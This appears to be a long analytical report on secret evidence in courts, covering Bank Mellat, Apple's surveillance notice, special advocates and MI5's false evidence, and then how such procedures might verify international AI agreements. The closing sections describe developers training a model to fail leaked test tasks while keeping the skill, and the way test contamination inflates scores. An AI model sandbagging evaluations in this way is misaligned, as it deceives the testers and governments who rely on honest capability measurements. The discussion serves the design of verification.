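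Earlier in the case, the secret evidence had helped to persuade Mitting that two of the bank's customers were part of the weapons programme, which the bank may have had no means of discovering. Nobody disputed this by the time of the appeal. The judges had to read the secret evidence to find out that it did not matter to the appeal, which shows how hard it is to refuse a party that says its secrets might matter. Neuberger told future courts to be robust about such requests, and told trial judges to identify in the open judgment every conclusion that rests partly on closed material. He also suggested that lawyers could sometimes discuss a closed document in open court by referring to it carefully, much as American lawyers do with the silent witness method.

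### Why the bank won

The bank won its appeal on two grounds, and Lord Sumption set out both in the leading judgment.

The first ground was that the Treasury had singled out Bank Mellat for no good reason. Ministers had told Parliament that this bank in particular was helping Iran's weapons programmes. After the bank served its evidence, the Treasury argued instead that it might be helping without knowing or wanting to. But that was true of any Iranian bank doing international business, and the order didn't restrict the others. A minister had also pointed out that traders could use other banks. Sumption accepted that courts should give the Treasury wide latitude over nuclear proliferation, but he held that singling out one bank was irrational and that the order was out of proportion to any good it could do.

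The second ground was that the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond before making the order. The Treasury argued that a warning would have let the bank rearrange its business to avoid the ban. Mitting had already rejected this, because the bank could do that just as easily afterwards. The Treasury also argued that the bank could not usefully comment on a partly secret case. Sumption was not persuaded, because the Treasury had managed to give the bank a gist during the litigation and could have given it the same gist before making the order.

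He also noted that the allegations were about specific facts, most of which the bank knew better than anyone. The Treasury knew that Bank Mellat had served companies tied to the weapons programmes, but not how this had happened, and it was wrong about who controlled the bank. It found this out only when it read the bank's evidence, after the order had taken effect. An intelligence agency can see that a payment went through an account without knowing what the bank's staff knew when they processed it.

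The order had expired long before the ruling in June 2013, because orders of this kind last a year.

### How much the bank had to be told the next time

The Treasury had meanwhile made two new orders, in 2011 and 2012, which avoided the first problem by covering every Iranian bank. Bank Mellat challenged those as well, and the Treasury again relied partly on closed material. The two sides spent years arguing over how much of it the bank should be told.

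The gists that the bank received were mostly general allegations that Iranian banks ran accounts for front companies and used deception to get round sanctions. They included only two examples. In one, Iran's atomic energy organisation had ordered a payment of "tens of millions of euro" in early 2011, which went from Bank Mellat in Tehran to another bank, Tejarat. In the other, Novin had held money with Bank Mellat and four other banks in 2010 and 2011. Bank Mellat's lawyers said that even these were too vague for it to work out what the Treasury was referring to. Unlike a man accused of attending a training camp in Dorset, who would know whether he had been there, a bank has to search its records, and several large transfers might fit the description.

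Under the strict rule in *AF*, people on control orders must know enough to answer the allegations against them. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2015), the Treasury argued that this rule protected personal liberty and did not extend to a bank. Lord Justice Richards disagreed in the Court of Appeal. He said that restrictions on doing business can be as serious for a bank as restrictions on liberty are for a person. The bank therefore had to know enough to refute the essential allegations as far as possible, not merely to deny them.

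The Treasury's second, better argument was that the new orders concerned the Iranian banking system as a whole, so the conduct of any particular bank hardly mattered, and the general case had already been disclosed. Richards rejected this too, but gave his reasons only in a closed judgment. He did say openly that if the Treasury relied on a specific allegation, Bank Mellat was entitled to know about it, even if it concerned a different bank. The Treasury could not withhold the allegation on the ground that Bank Mellat would probably have nothing to say about it.

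This applied even though Chamberlain, again a special advocate for the bank, had accepted that disclosing any of the withheld material would harm national security. As in SIAC, the Treasury could still keep the material secret, but it then risked being unable to rely on it. Mr Justice Ouseley, who later reviewed the 2013 Act, had decided in 2014 that the bank already knew enough. He worried that requiring enough detail to refute an allegation would leave very little closed, and said the line between an allegation and the evidence for it was sometimes "wholly illusory". This is a real difficulty with payments, because the date and amount the bank needed to find a transfer might also reveal which of its correspondents was talking to British intelligence.

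The Court of Appeal overruled him and sent the question back to the High Court, which decided it again in November 2017, as European Sanctions' *Administrative Court re-determines disclosure issues in Bank Mellat damages action* (2017) reports. The last of the orders had ended in January 2013, but the bank was suing for damages, and the Treasury settled the claim in 2019 on confidential terms.

### What American agencies must show a company

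American courts have also required the government to tell companies more, but they have stopped short of the rule in *AF*.

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012, in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training. A committee of officials that reviews foreign investment objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met the officials and answered their questions, but nobody had told it what evidence they had. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court held that this violated the company's constitutional right to due process, which entitled it to notice of the decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence.

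The ruling did not require the government to disclose or summarise classified material, so how much it helps a company depends on whether the government's real reasons appear in unclassified documents. If officials feared that someone might watch the Navy from a turbine, the main evidence could be a map of the site, and Ralls could offer to move the turbines. But if their fear came from an intercepted call, Ralls might receive many documents that had little to do with the decision.

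The Ninth Circuit went further on classified evidence in an earlier case, *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2011). The Treasury had frozen the assets of Al-Haramain's American branch, the charity that Pete Seda had helped to set up, and in 2004 designated it as a supporter of terrorism. The court held that officials could rely on classified evidence without showing it to the charity, but that they should have tried to reduce the unfairness where they could, by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the material. It also found that they had given the charity timely notice of only one of their three reasons for the designation.

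The charity still lost on the designation because the judges read the classified record and concluded that these failures had not affected the outcome. The House of Lords rejected that reasoning in *AF*. A court may therefore criticise an American agency for giving too little notice but leave its order in place, whereas the British Treasury must disclose more or stop relying on the evidence.

### Forced sales in the UK

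The UK now has a power like the one used against Ralls. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block or undo a purchase on security grounds. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales. A month later they ordered LetterOne, an investment firm founded by Russian businessmen, to sell Upp, a broadband company in the east of England.

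The public notices gave the reasons in a few lines. In Nexperia's case, they were the technology that might result if the factory resumed making a more advanced kind of chip, and access to expertise in the area. In LetterOne's, they were its ultimate owners and Upp's growing fibre network. A company can learn from such notices roughly what worries ministers, but hardly enough to show that the worry is mistaken or to design a remedy short of a sale.

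Both companies asked for judicial review. LetterOne's case reached judgment first, in November 2024. The High Court heard part of it in closed session, with special advocates acting for LetterOne, and dismissed the claim. By then LetterOne had sold Upp to Virgin Media O2, and Nexperia had sold the factory to Vishay, an American company. If a court later found an order unlawful, it could award money but could not easily return a business that someone else now owned. A company facing a forced sale may therefore benefit more from learning about the case against it before the minister decides than from having a special advocate two years later.

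### Sealed testimony in the Huawei trial

A company has more protection in a criminal case. American prosecutors have accused Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, of bank fraud, evading sanctions on Iran and stealing trade secrets. Its trial opened in Brooklyn in September 2026, after Judge Ann Donnelly told prospective jurors that China and the Communist Party were "not on trial".

On 18 September she granted the government's request to close the courtroom for three witnesses. The request and all arguments for and against it were under seal, and she said she would give her reasons in a later opinion. The public was to get redacted transcripts as soon as possible after each witness testified. Lee (2026), a journalist who had filed an objection to the closure, reported in *EDNY Extra* from outside the sealed courtroom on 2 October that he had received no ruling on his objection.

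Huawei's lawyers stayed in the room and could hear and cross-examine these witnesses. This was a closed court, which Lord Dyson distinguished from a closed material procedure in *Al Rawi*, and nobody was asking the jury to convict on evidence the defence had not heard. According to Lee, however, Donnelly said that everyone who was not a lawyer for Huawei or the government had to leave. If she meant that literally, Huawei's executives and engineers had to leave too. Its lawyers would then, like cleared counsel, have had to question witnesses about technical matters without a client beside them to point out mistakes.

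### Three kinds of hearing in Apple's case

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance in the UK, has a more finely graded system. It has been using this system in a dispute over a technical capability notice that the Home Secretary gave to Apple. Such a notice requires a company to keep the ability to help with surveillance warrants. According to press reports, this one required Apple to be able to hand over its users' data in readable form. Apple cannot do this when customers turn on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys on their own devices. Apple withdrew the setting from new users in the UK in February 2025 and challenged the notice.

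Nobody has accused Apple of wrongdoing. The case matters here because two sets of claimants knew different amounts. Apple had the notice but was forbidden by law to reveal it. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals had brought their own claim, and officially did not know whether the notice existed. As the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) explains in its judgment of 19 November, it therefore divided a hearing in September into three parts:

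| Part of the hearing | Who took part | Who was shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Apple, the campaigners, the Home Secretary | Nobody |
| Private | Apple, the Home Secretary | The campaigners and the public |
| Closed | The Home Secretary | Apple, the campaigners and the public |

Jason Beer, a barrister instructed by the tribunal, attended as its counsel. In the private part he made arguments supporting the campaigners' interests, and in the closed part he did the same for the campaigners and Apple. The tribunal wrote a judgment for each of the three parts.

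The private middle tier was useful because Apple's lawyers could correct technical mistakes there directly, which left less for Beer to handle alone. With only open and closed hearings, the tribunal might have had to discuss the notice without Apple, even though Apple had read it and understands its own encryption better than any official.

Beer's role resembles a special advocate's but differs in some ways. The tribunal chose him, so he was independent of the Home Secretary, but neither Apple nor the campaigners had any say. He also had to speak for both. This did little harm in September, because they agreed that the notice's existence should be public. It could be awkward later if, for example, the campaigners wanted the tribunal to publish details of Apple's systems that Apple preferred to keep confidential.

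### Whether the government could neither confirm nor deny

The Home Secretary argued that even confirming that the notice existed would damage national security. The policy of neither confirming nor denying has a sensible basis. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that it works only if the government applies it consistently. If ministers denied every false report and stayed silent about the true ones, their silence would reveal which reports were true.

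The tribunal has often worked around the policy by hearing cases on assumed facts. For example, it assumes that an agency collects a certain kind of data, hears public argument about whether that would be lawful, and then applies the answer to the real facts in a closed hearing. It had planned to hear much of Apple's first claim this way, according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*. That claim ended after circumstances changed, and Apple brought a second one in July 2026.

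This time the tribunal rejected the use of the policy. Its rules forbid it to reveal anything that would harm national security, and it normally accepts the Home Secretary's view of what would. But according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the three judges, one of them Chamberlain, examined her evidence closely. Her witness said that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny any notice. Yet *The Times* had attributed its story to Home Office sources, and the *Financial Times* had quoted senior British officials on the row with Washington. The witness said that an investigation had identified no government source, but gave no details of the investigation. In April 2025, despite the government's objections, the tribunal had made public that Apple was bringing a case about such notices, and the Home Secretary offered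 no assessment that this had done any harm.

Two members of the US Congress wrote in a letter that the British government had let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden the company to discuss the matter further with Congress.

Crane (2026) reports in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* that the judges inferred that the government had authorised the press briefings. Together with the permission to brief American officials, this meant that the government had already abandoned its policy. Anyone with a passing interest in the subject knew about the notice, so confirming it would do no damage, and the judges then did so. Keenan and Basri write that no British court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

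They link the judges' scepticism to an earlier case in which MI5 had given a court false evidence. The High Court said in that case that the respect judges owe to official security assessments depends on their confidence in how officials prepare them. It also held that a government relying on this policy must tell the court about any arguable departure from it, and whether anyone authorised that departure.

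The ruling will not help many other claimants, because it depended on the government's own disclosures to reporters and to Washington. Had officials said nothing, the Home Secretary's argument would have been much stronger, and the campaigners might still be arguing about a notice that nobody would admit existed. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the notice's content remains unpublished and that the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Unless the tribunal releases more by then, the campaigners will have to argue in public that a notice they have never read is unlawful, and Beer will have to tell the judges in private whether their arguments fit what it says.

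## How well the procedures work: results, errors and complaints

The UK government has to tell Parliament every year how often courts have used the closed procedure in the Justice and Security Act. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) has the latest count, for the year to 24 June 2025. Public authorities made 13 applications. Judges allowed 16 closed procedures, seven of them in response to applications from earlier years, and nobody asked a judge to end one.

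Claimants can apply too, but hardly ever do. The one application of the 13 that the ministry lists as not made by the Secretary of State came from another minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. Only one of the 62 cases in the ministry's table shows an application by a claimant's solicitor, in Northern Ireland in 2021. Lord Dyson predicted something like this in *Al Rawi*, when he pointed out that only the side holding the documents knows whether a closed procedure would help it.

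Eleven of the 13 applications concerned Afghans trying to come to the UK or bring their families, probably because of the Ministry of Defence data breach. The total may therefore fall now that the breach is public. Another 12 of the listed cases are damages claims in Northern Ireland, several about murders or beatings that the claimants blame on informers working for the state. In its reply to the Ouseley review, the government admits that nobody anticipated so many cases from Northern Ireland when the Act went through Parliament. In *The Motion What I Wrote*, Thompson (2026) treats the Northern Irish cases as proof of his 2013 argument that a secret procedure will be put to new uses once it exists.

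These cases can be very slow. Simone Higgins and Anthony Lee sued the Northern Irish police over their arrest and prosecution for offences linked to incendiary devices. The police applied for a closed procedure in January 2016 and got it that October. In June 2017 they asked to withhold particular material, and the court took four years to decide. It dismissed both claims in 2025.

### What the count leaves out

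The ministry counts only cases under the 2013 Act. Its figures exclude SIAC appeals and closed hearings in employment tribunals, the Parole Board and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, so the total number of people who face closed evidence each year must be higher.

The figures also show very little about who wins. The ministry marks 26 cases as concluded, but names the winner in the outcome column for only one, Higgins and Lee's. Four of the 13 applications were made in cases that ended with no closed procedure allowed. Because there is no column for refusals, a reader cannot tell whether the judge refused those applications or the parties settled first.

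Judges gave five closed and six open judgments on the substance of cases during the year. Nobody outside the closed hearings can read the closed judgments, so outsiders cannot check whether the secret evidence was strong.

The lack of revocations is also hard to interpret. Thompson reviewed the government's earlier reports and found that nobody had ever applied for one. Perhaps judges allow the procedure only where a case needs it. But the excluded party also has little basis for arguing that the need has passed, because it cannot see the material, and the government has no reason to give up a procedure it asked for.

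### How often special advocates succeed

Researchers have examined SIAC's open judgments to find out how often special advocates succeed, but counting wins cannot answer that. An appellant may win on the open evidence alone. If the closed argument did make the difference, the explanation will usually be in the closed judgment. An advocate's best work may also lead to no judgment, because a government that learns its evidence is weak can withdraw the decision or pay to settle.

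Al-Libi's case shows how little the public learns about closed proceedings. When Rachel Toney succeeded in a dispute over document searches, al-Libi's own lawyers learned of it because Chamberlain mentioned it in a short open session after a largely closed hearing. If he had not, an outsider reading the file would have seen only a new timetable.

Several special advocates told researchers in interviews that working in closed hearings did not make them less willing to challenge the government's case. But judges often treated intelligence officers as experts, and the advocates found that expertise hard to challenge. In an ordinary case a barrister would call an opposing expert, but special advocates have almost never done so. The Supreme Court's ruling in *U3* that SIAC should give the Home Secretary's assessment very considerable weight must have made challenging the officers' evidence harder.

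A low success rate could mean that special advocates are ineffective or that the government brings strong cases. To find out which, someone would have to compare the closed evidence with what later turned out to be true, and nobody has been able to do that except by accident.

### The Ouseley review

As a check, Parliament had required an independent review of the Act after its first five years, which ended in June 2018. The government did not appoint Sir Duncan Ouseley to carry it out until February 2021. He finished within a year. The government published his report in November 2022 and replied to it on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for a general election.

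Overall, Ouseley found that the Act was achieving its aims and working broadly as Parliament had intended, and that most of the fears MPs and peers had expressed about its operation had not come true. His conclusions deserve some weight, since he had read a good deal of closed material as a judge and collected evidence from critics as well as from the government. But his terms of reference covered only how the procedure had worked, not whether Parliament should have created it.

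The government's case for the procedure is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Ministers described the choice in 2013 as "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all". Under public interest immunity, a government accused of complicity in torture might have to pay a claimant whose allegations were false, and the public would assume they were true. Immunity can also hurt claimants, because if a secret file shows that officials behaved disgracefully, a successful immunity claim keeps it from everyone on the claimant's side. In a closed procedure, a special advocate can read the file and use it. A claimant like al-Libi has no evidence of his own about what British officials wrote to the CIA, so he may gain more from this than he loses by not seeing a file that would otherwise play no part in the case.

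Settlements weaken this defence. One of the Act's stated aims was to let judges rule on serious allegations so that the government did not have to pay to settle them. Yet the government still settles some of these claims, as it did Abu Zubaydah's in 2025. It may now get better terms because it could use its secret evidence at trial, but the public still does not learn whether the allegations were true.

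### The government's reply

Ouseley made 20 recommendations. The government agreed to propose several changes to the court rules. One would let judges ask to see a draft of the secret defence before deciding whether to allow a closed procedure. Another would let special advocates file their own closed statement of the claimant's case, which should make it harder for the government to ignore a point that only the advocates have spotted.

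The government also agreed to build an electronic database of closed judgments, with summaries of the legal points. It gave no date and warned that the work would take some time. Closed judgments can contain rulings of law that affect later cases, but the only central collection was a library of paper copies at the Royal Courts of Justice. Lawyers on both sides mostly relied on colleagues' memories, and the government's lawyers will usually remember more because they act in nearly all of these cases.

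Ministers turned down four of the recommendations. Two concerned delays and witness statements in Northern Ireland. Ministers also refused to write a specific rule for adding a defendant who can be named only in the closed case, because they thought the general rules already allowed it. The most contentious refusal was over special advocates attending mediation. The government argued that mediation deals almost entirely with open matters, and that it takes place in ordinary rooms where an advocate might reveal closed material by accident. The concern about accidental disclosure is fair, but the government could meet it by speaking to the advocate separately somewhere secure. The argument that mediation is mostly open misses Ouseley's point that the closed evidence affects how much a claim is worth even if nobody mentions it.

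The government also disagreed with Ouseley on a point that it did not list as a refusal in its reply. He thought that not every appointment needed a taint check, in which officials look for secrets an advocate might carry over from earlier cases. The government said that every appointment did, even when the lawyer was new to the role.

The High Court rules now recognise agreed contact between special advocates and excluded parties, and the ministry's annual report now lists individual cases. Ouseley also asked for the report to state whether a case had settled and to include an annex listing unsolved problems with support for special advocates. The report published in June 2026 has no such annex. It came out a year after the period it covers, although Ouseley thought even a six-month delay might be at the limit of what the Act allows.

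### Twenty-five special advocates refuse new work

On 15 April 2024, six weeks before the government replied to Ouseley, 25 special advocates told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. They were most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and 16 of them were King's Counsel, the senior rank of barrister. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), they complained that poor support, worst in Northern Ireland, made an unfair system more unfair than it had to be and harmed the excluded parties without their knowledge. They did not object to closed procedures as such, and they continued with cases they had already taken.

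The refusal mattered because the government cannot rely on closed material without a special advocate. The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg gave the example at the time of a new High Court order that could lead to special advocates representing a former civil servant suspected of leaking secrets, but that might have no effect if none would act.

The reply's rejections and vague promises disappointed Angus McCullough, who had stopped taking new cases in October 2023. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) calls the promises "open-ended declarations of intent". On 1 July 2024 almost every special advocate on the list signed a letter of protest to the Attorney General. According to McCullough (2024), those who had refused new work were still refusing it, and all but one of the other signatories were keeping their positions under review.

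A new government took office that week, with an Attorney General, Richard Hermer, who had worked on closed cases as a barrister. The advocates do not appear to have announced since then whether their refusal continues. Judges still allowed 16 more closed procedures in the following year, and al-Libi got the two special advocates he had asked for in mid-2024. *Solicitors Journal* reported that the government also invited applications from junior barristers and solicitors with at least five years' advocacy experience. The government opened a separate competition that September with its *Information for Applicants (Scotland)* (2024).

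New recruits can keep the courts running, but they cannot quickly replace advocates who have spent twenty years learning how the agencies record and present intelligence. Sometimes a mistake comes to light only because an advocate remembers other cases.

### One passport, two men

In 2006 the government relied on closed evidence about the same false passport in two separate SIAC cases, attributing it to one man in one case and to someone else in the other. Each account made sense on its own, and the judges hearing one case had no reason to look at the papers in the other.

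A special advocate found the contradiction only because the same advocate happened to be acting in both cases. Neither appellant could have found it, because each would have needed to know what the government was telling SIAC about a stranger. A gist might have prompted each man to deny that he had used the passport, but SIAC would have expected that denial whether or not it was true.

This was a success for the special advocate system, and Chamberlain's judgment in *Al-Libi* mentions others like it, but the procedure isn't designed to produce them. The taint check tends to keep advocates away from cases that overlap with their earlier ones, and Chamberlain's ruling on the files that officials took from Toney's safe means that advocates need permission to reuse papers. The obvious remedy would be for the agencies to check their own evidence across cases, since they hold both files, although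 they also held both in 2006.

### The journalist who kept his recordings

In a more recent case, special advocates asked the right question but received a false answer. In early 2022 the Attorney General went to court to stop the BBC from naming X, a violent extremist who was an MI5 informer. X had abused two women and had told one of them, Beth, that he worked for MI5. A senior MI5 officer testified that the agency had followed its usual policy and neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC's reporter, Daniel de Simone, that X was an informer.

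That was untrue. In June 2020, MI5's head of communications had told de Simone, with authorisation, that X was an informer. When the special advocates representing the BBC's interests in the closed hearings asked about MI5's evidence, MI5 repeated the false account in more detail. It later used the same evidence in Beth's case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and in a related High Court claim.

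The court found out only because de Simone came across his notes and recordings of the conversations, according to the summary of the Divisional Court's judgment in *HM Attorney General v BBC; R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025). No safeguard inside the procedure had worked. The judges wrote that special advocates, courts and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the agencies, all depend on the agencies being candid. De Simone could correct MI5 because he had taken part in the conversations and recorded them. Few people accused on the basis of intelligence will have a recording of the relevant event, and many will not know which event it is.

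MI5's own inquiries blamed a series of mistakes and found no deliberate attempt to mislead. The judges held that these inquiries were seriously flawed and could not be relied on, and asked for another under the Commissioner. Sir John Goldring carried it out (Irwin Mitchell, *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts*, 2026). He found that MI5 had repeatedly given "a false account", and the Home Secretary promised tighter oversight (Lawless, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). MI5 apologised to Beth and paid her compensation.

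On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt of court proceedings against MI5 or any of its officers would not be in the public interest, but it left open the possibility of a police investigation (The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026)). In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator DAT Green called the decision "remarkable and depressing". The judges were concerned that a fine would take money from counter-terrorism work. Green was unconvinced, because courts fine charities and water companies that could also have spent the money better. He accepted that MI5 staff disputed some of the findings against them and that a court could not simply adopt another investigator's conclusions. Still, if MI5 faces no penalty even when its false evidence comes to light, its officers' main reason to check their statements carefully is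 professional pride.

The Ministry of Justice lists the BBC case in its annual table as an "application for injunction" that is "ongoing". Nothing in the entry shows that the evidence was false.

### The form filled in backwards

Police handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, when she tried to board a flight at San Francisco in January 2005, because her name was on the US government's no-fly list. She was using a wheelchair after surgery, and her teenage daughter was watching. The government let her leave the next day but then revoked her visa, so she could not return. She sued in 2006.

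In November 2004 an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, put Rahinah Ibrahim on the no-fly list by mistake. The form told agents to tick the lists that a person should be kept off, but Kelley read it as asking which lists she should be on. The government eventually conceded that she posed no threat to national security.

The mistake took almost nine years to come to light. The government twice persuaded the trial court to dismiss all or part of the case, and an appeal court revived it both times. In April 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the state secrets privilege over some of the information. He assured the court that he was not doing so to conceal an administrative error, and there is no reason to think he knew of one. Kelley learned of his mistake that September, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath before the trial. In January 2014, in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*,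 Judge William Alsup compared the mistake to a surgeon amputating the wrong finger and ruled for Ibrahim.

Lawyers who took Ibrahim's instructions found this error through ordinary pre-trial questioning. They had permission to see some sensitive security information but not classified documents. A gist would probably not have been enough to reveal the error. If the government had told Ibrahim that an agent had put her on the list, she could have said that she was harmless, but she knew nothing about the form. A special advocate could have read the form and might have wondered why an agent would bar a student from flying without recording a reason, but someone still had to ask Kelley, because only he knew what he had meant.

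In British closed hearings, the agency's witness often speaks for the organisation and did not do the work in question. Such a witness could have honestly confirmed that the form put Ibrahim on the no-fly list. After the BBC case, the Divisional Court said that evidence should come from the person with the most direct knowledge of the matter, or else the witness should name the people who supplied it. If agencies follow this guidance, special advocates should have a better chance of catching mistakes like Kelley's.

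### Three documents and one source

Huzaifa Parhat's lawyers found a different weakness, in the documents themselves. The United States held Parhat, a member of the mostly Muslim Uighur people of western China, at Guantanamo Bay. A military panel classed him as an enemy combatant because of his links with a Uighur group that the panel believed was associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Nobody claimed that he had fought against the United States. He had no lawyer before the panel and could not see the classified evidence.

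When Parhat challenged the decision in a federal appeals court, his lawyers had security clearances and could read the classified evidence. The important claims about the Uighur group came from a few government documents, which used words such as "reported" and "suspected" and rarely gave a source. The government argued that the claims were reliable because they appeared in several documents. Parhat's lawyers replied that the documents might all be repeating the same source, quite possibly the Chinese government, which had its own reasons for calling Uighurs terrorists.

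In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), the court found that it could not tell whether the government's claims were true. Judge Merrick Garland quoted Lewis Carroll's Bellman, who insists that whatever he says three times is true, and held that repeating the claims did not make them more reliable. The court ordered the government to release Parhat, transfer him or hold a new hearing with better evidence. Parhat went to Bermuda the following year.

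Here cleared counsel noticed that the documents gave no sources. A special advocate could have noticed this too, since it required no information from Parhat. The military panel, which had no lawyer before it arguing the other side, had read the same classified documents and accepted them.

A special advocate would have found it harder to detect the Treasury's mistake about who controlled Bank Mellat, because the intelligence could have looked sound, and correcting the mistake took evidence from the bank itself.

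## What changes when the accused is a state

Bank Mellat could correct the Treasury's mistake because it could take the Treasury to a court that both had to obey. A government accused of breaking an AI agreement would probably have no such court to go to. The British and American procedures depend on at least six things that a national legal system supplies:

- a judge who can see everything and bind both sides
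- a single system of security clearances
- prison for people who leak
- an accuser that a court can make lose
- a standing pool of trusted lawyers
- the accused's right to a fair hearing

Between rival states, most of these are missing and the others exist only in a weak form.

### What states have instead

When officials emptied Rachel Toney's safe, Chamberlain could read MI6's reasons and order the papers back. The nearest equivalent for states, the International Court of Justice, can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. It can ask a state for a secret document but cannot seize it. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after mines off Albania damaged two British warships, Britain refused to produce its naval orders, and the court did not hold the refusal alone against Britain.

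States also have to trust the judges. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 over its support for the Contra rebels. The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985, partly because it would not put sensitive intelligence before a court that included judges from Soviet-bloc countries. The court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

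Clearances raise a similar problem. A British special advocate or an American defence lawyer is cleared by the government whose secrets are involved, and no single clearance would satisfy both Washington and Beijing. Allies can come closer to a shared arrangement. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint assessment by British and American government testers of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But those two governments trust each other, and a dispute with China would need someone the Chinese government also trusted.

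Clearances also work partly because leaking is a crime. Suppose an American tester let a Chinese scientist read some secret tasks on condition that she kept them from her government. That government would be unlikely to punish her for breaking the promise, and might punish her for keeping it. The Americans could refuse to work with her again, but by then her government would have the tasks.

The penalties that SIAC and American judges can impose for withholding evidence work because the government needs a ruling to get what it wants. A state accusing another state can often act without one. In the week of the November 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should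 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The department did not first have to persuade a tribunal that China had broken an agreement. An accuser that wants other countries to join its sanctions must persuade them, but allies who already share its suspicions may not ask for much proof.

There is no pool of special advocates for AI disputes. They would have to understand how AI tests are written and scored, and have the trust of both governments. States sometimes accept international inspectors, but on their own terms. Under nuclear safeguards agreements, a government can object to particular inspectors, and in 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the most experienced ones. The UK's taint check can also exclude the special advocate who knows most.

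The right to a fair hearing is the hardest of the six to carry over. The Strasbourg detainees and Bank Mellat relied on a human rights convention that protects people and companies against governments. A government cannot claim that protection. It is entitled to equal treatment once a case reaches an international court, but outside court it gets only what the treaty and the owner of the secret allow. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked Iran to answer intelligence from other governments that pointed to work on a nuclear warhead, but it did not have permission to give Iran copies of much of it. Iran called the documents forgeries, which it could hardly prove without studying them. The agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a co-ordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, so the accusation seems to have been largely right, but an innocent government would have had the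 same difficulty defending itself.

A state needs this protection less than a person does, because it has laboratories, diplomats and intelligence services, and nobody can jail it. The stronger reason to let it answer is practical, since a false accusation could bring sanctions or end the agreement, and a government that expects to face tests it can never examine may refuse to sign.

### A secret source and a withheld test

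In the invented Leeds case, disclosing the payment could get the informer killed, but it could not change what had happened in the café. Showing an accused government the tasks in an AI test could change the results the next time the test is run, though it usually puts nobody's life at risk.

Suppose a test consists of 200 tasks in which a model tries to break into simulated computer networks, and an agreement forbids any model that can complete more than half. If the accused government gets the tasks, its developers can train the next model to fail them while keeping the skill. A list of the tasks' topics would help less with training, but it would show the developers what the tester can detect. If every task involves an office network, they learn that the test doesn't check for attacks on phones.

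Some of this damage can be repaired. A tester who discloses 50 tasks can write 50 more, though this takes money and experts' time, whereas an agency cannot make an exposed informer safe again. Disclosure spoils later tests that use the same tasks, including tests of other countries' models if the accused passes the tasks on. It does not spoil a result the tester already has, provided that both sides can still examine the same unaltered copy of the model.

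The accused can also do more with a disclosed test than with a disclosed allegation, because a government that has both the tasks and the model can rerun the test, compare scores and look for marking errors. But the material most useful for checking the result is also the most useful to a government that wants to cheat.

Some cases would involve both kinds of secret. If the accuser tested a model that anyone can download, it has only the test to protect. If the model was running privately on the other country's servers, the accuser may also have to protect the person who gave it access.

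The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how an innocent change could be hard to tell from cheating. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Moonshot later reduced the hacking abilities of a newer version, K3.1 Pro. Neither article suggests that Moonshot cheated. But if K3.1 Pro scored lower on the same test, the testers would need tasks that Moonshot had never seen to find out whether the company had removed the skill or merely taught the model to fail.

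### How much a score loses when the test leaks

The best recent measurements come from ordinary tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models' scores on published questions with their scores on reworded versions that require the same skill. Other researchers had trained the 74 small models in known ways, including some on the test questions themselves. After a correction for rewording that made questions harder, models trained on the test questions had an advantage of about 19 percentage points on the original wording. Models trained only on legitimate practice material had no such advantage.

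In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect, though they leaked only half of the questions. They trained models on worked answers and then gave them six tests. One model averaged 38.4% after clean training and 47.2% when the training also included the leaked half. Another rose from about 33% to 41%. If an agreement had set a limit of 45%, the leak alone would have pushed the first model over it.

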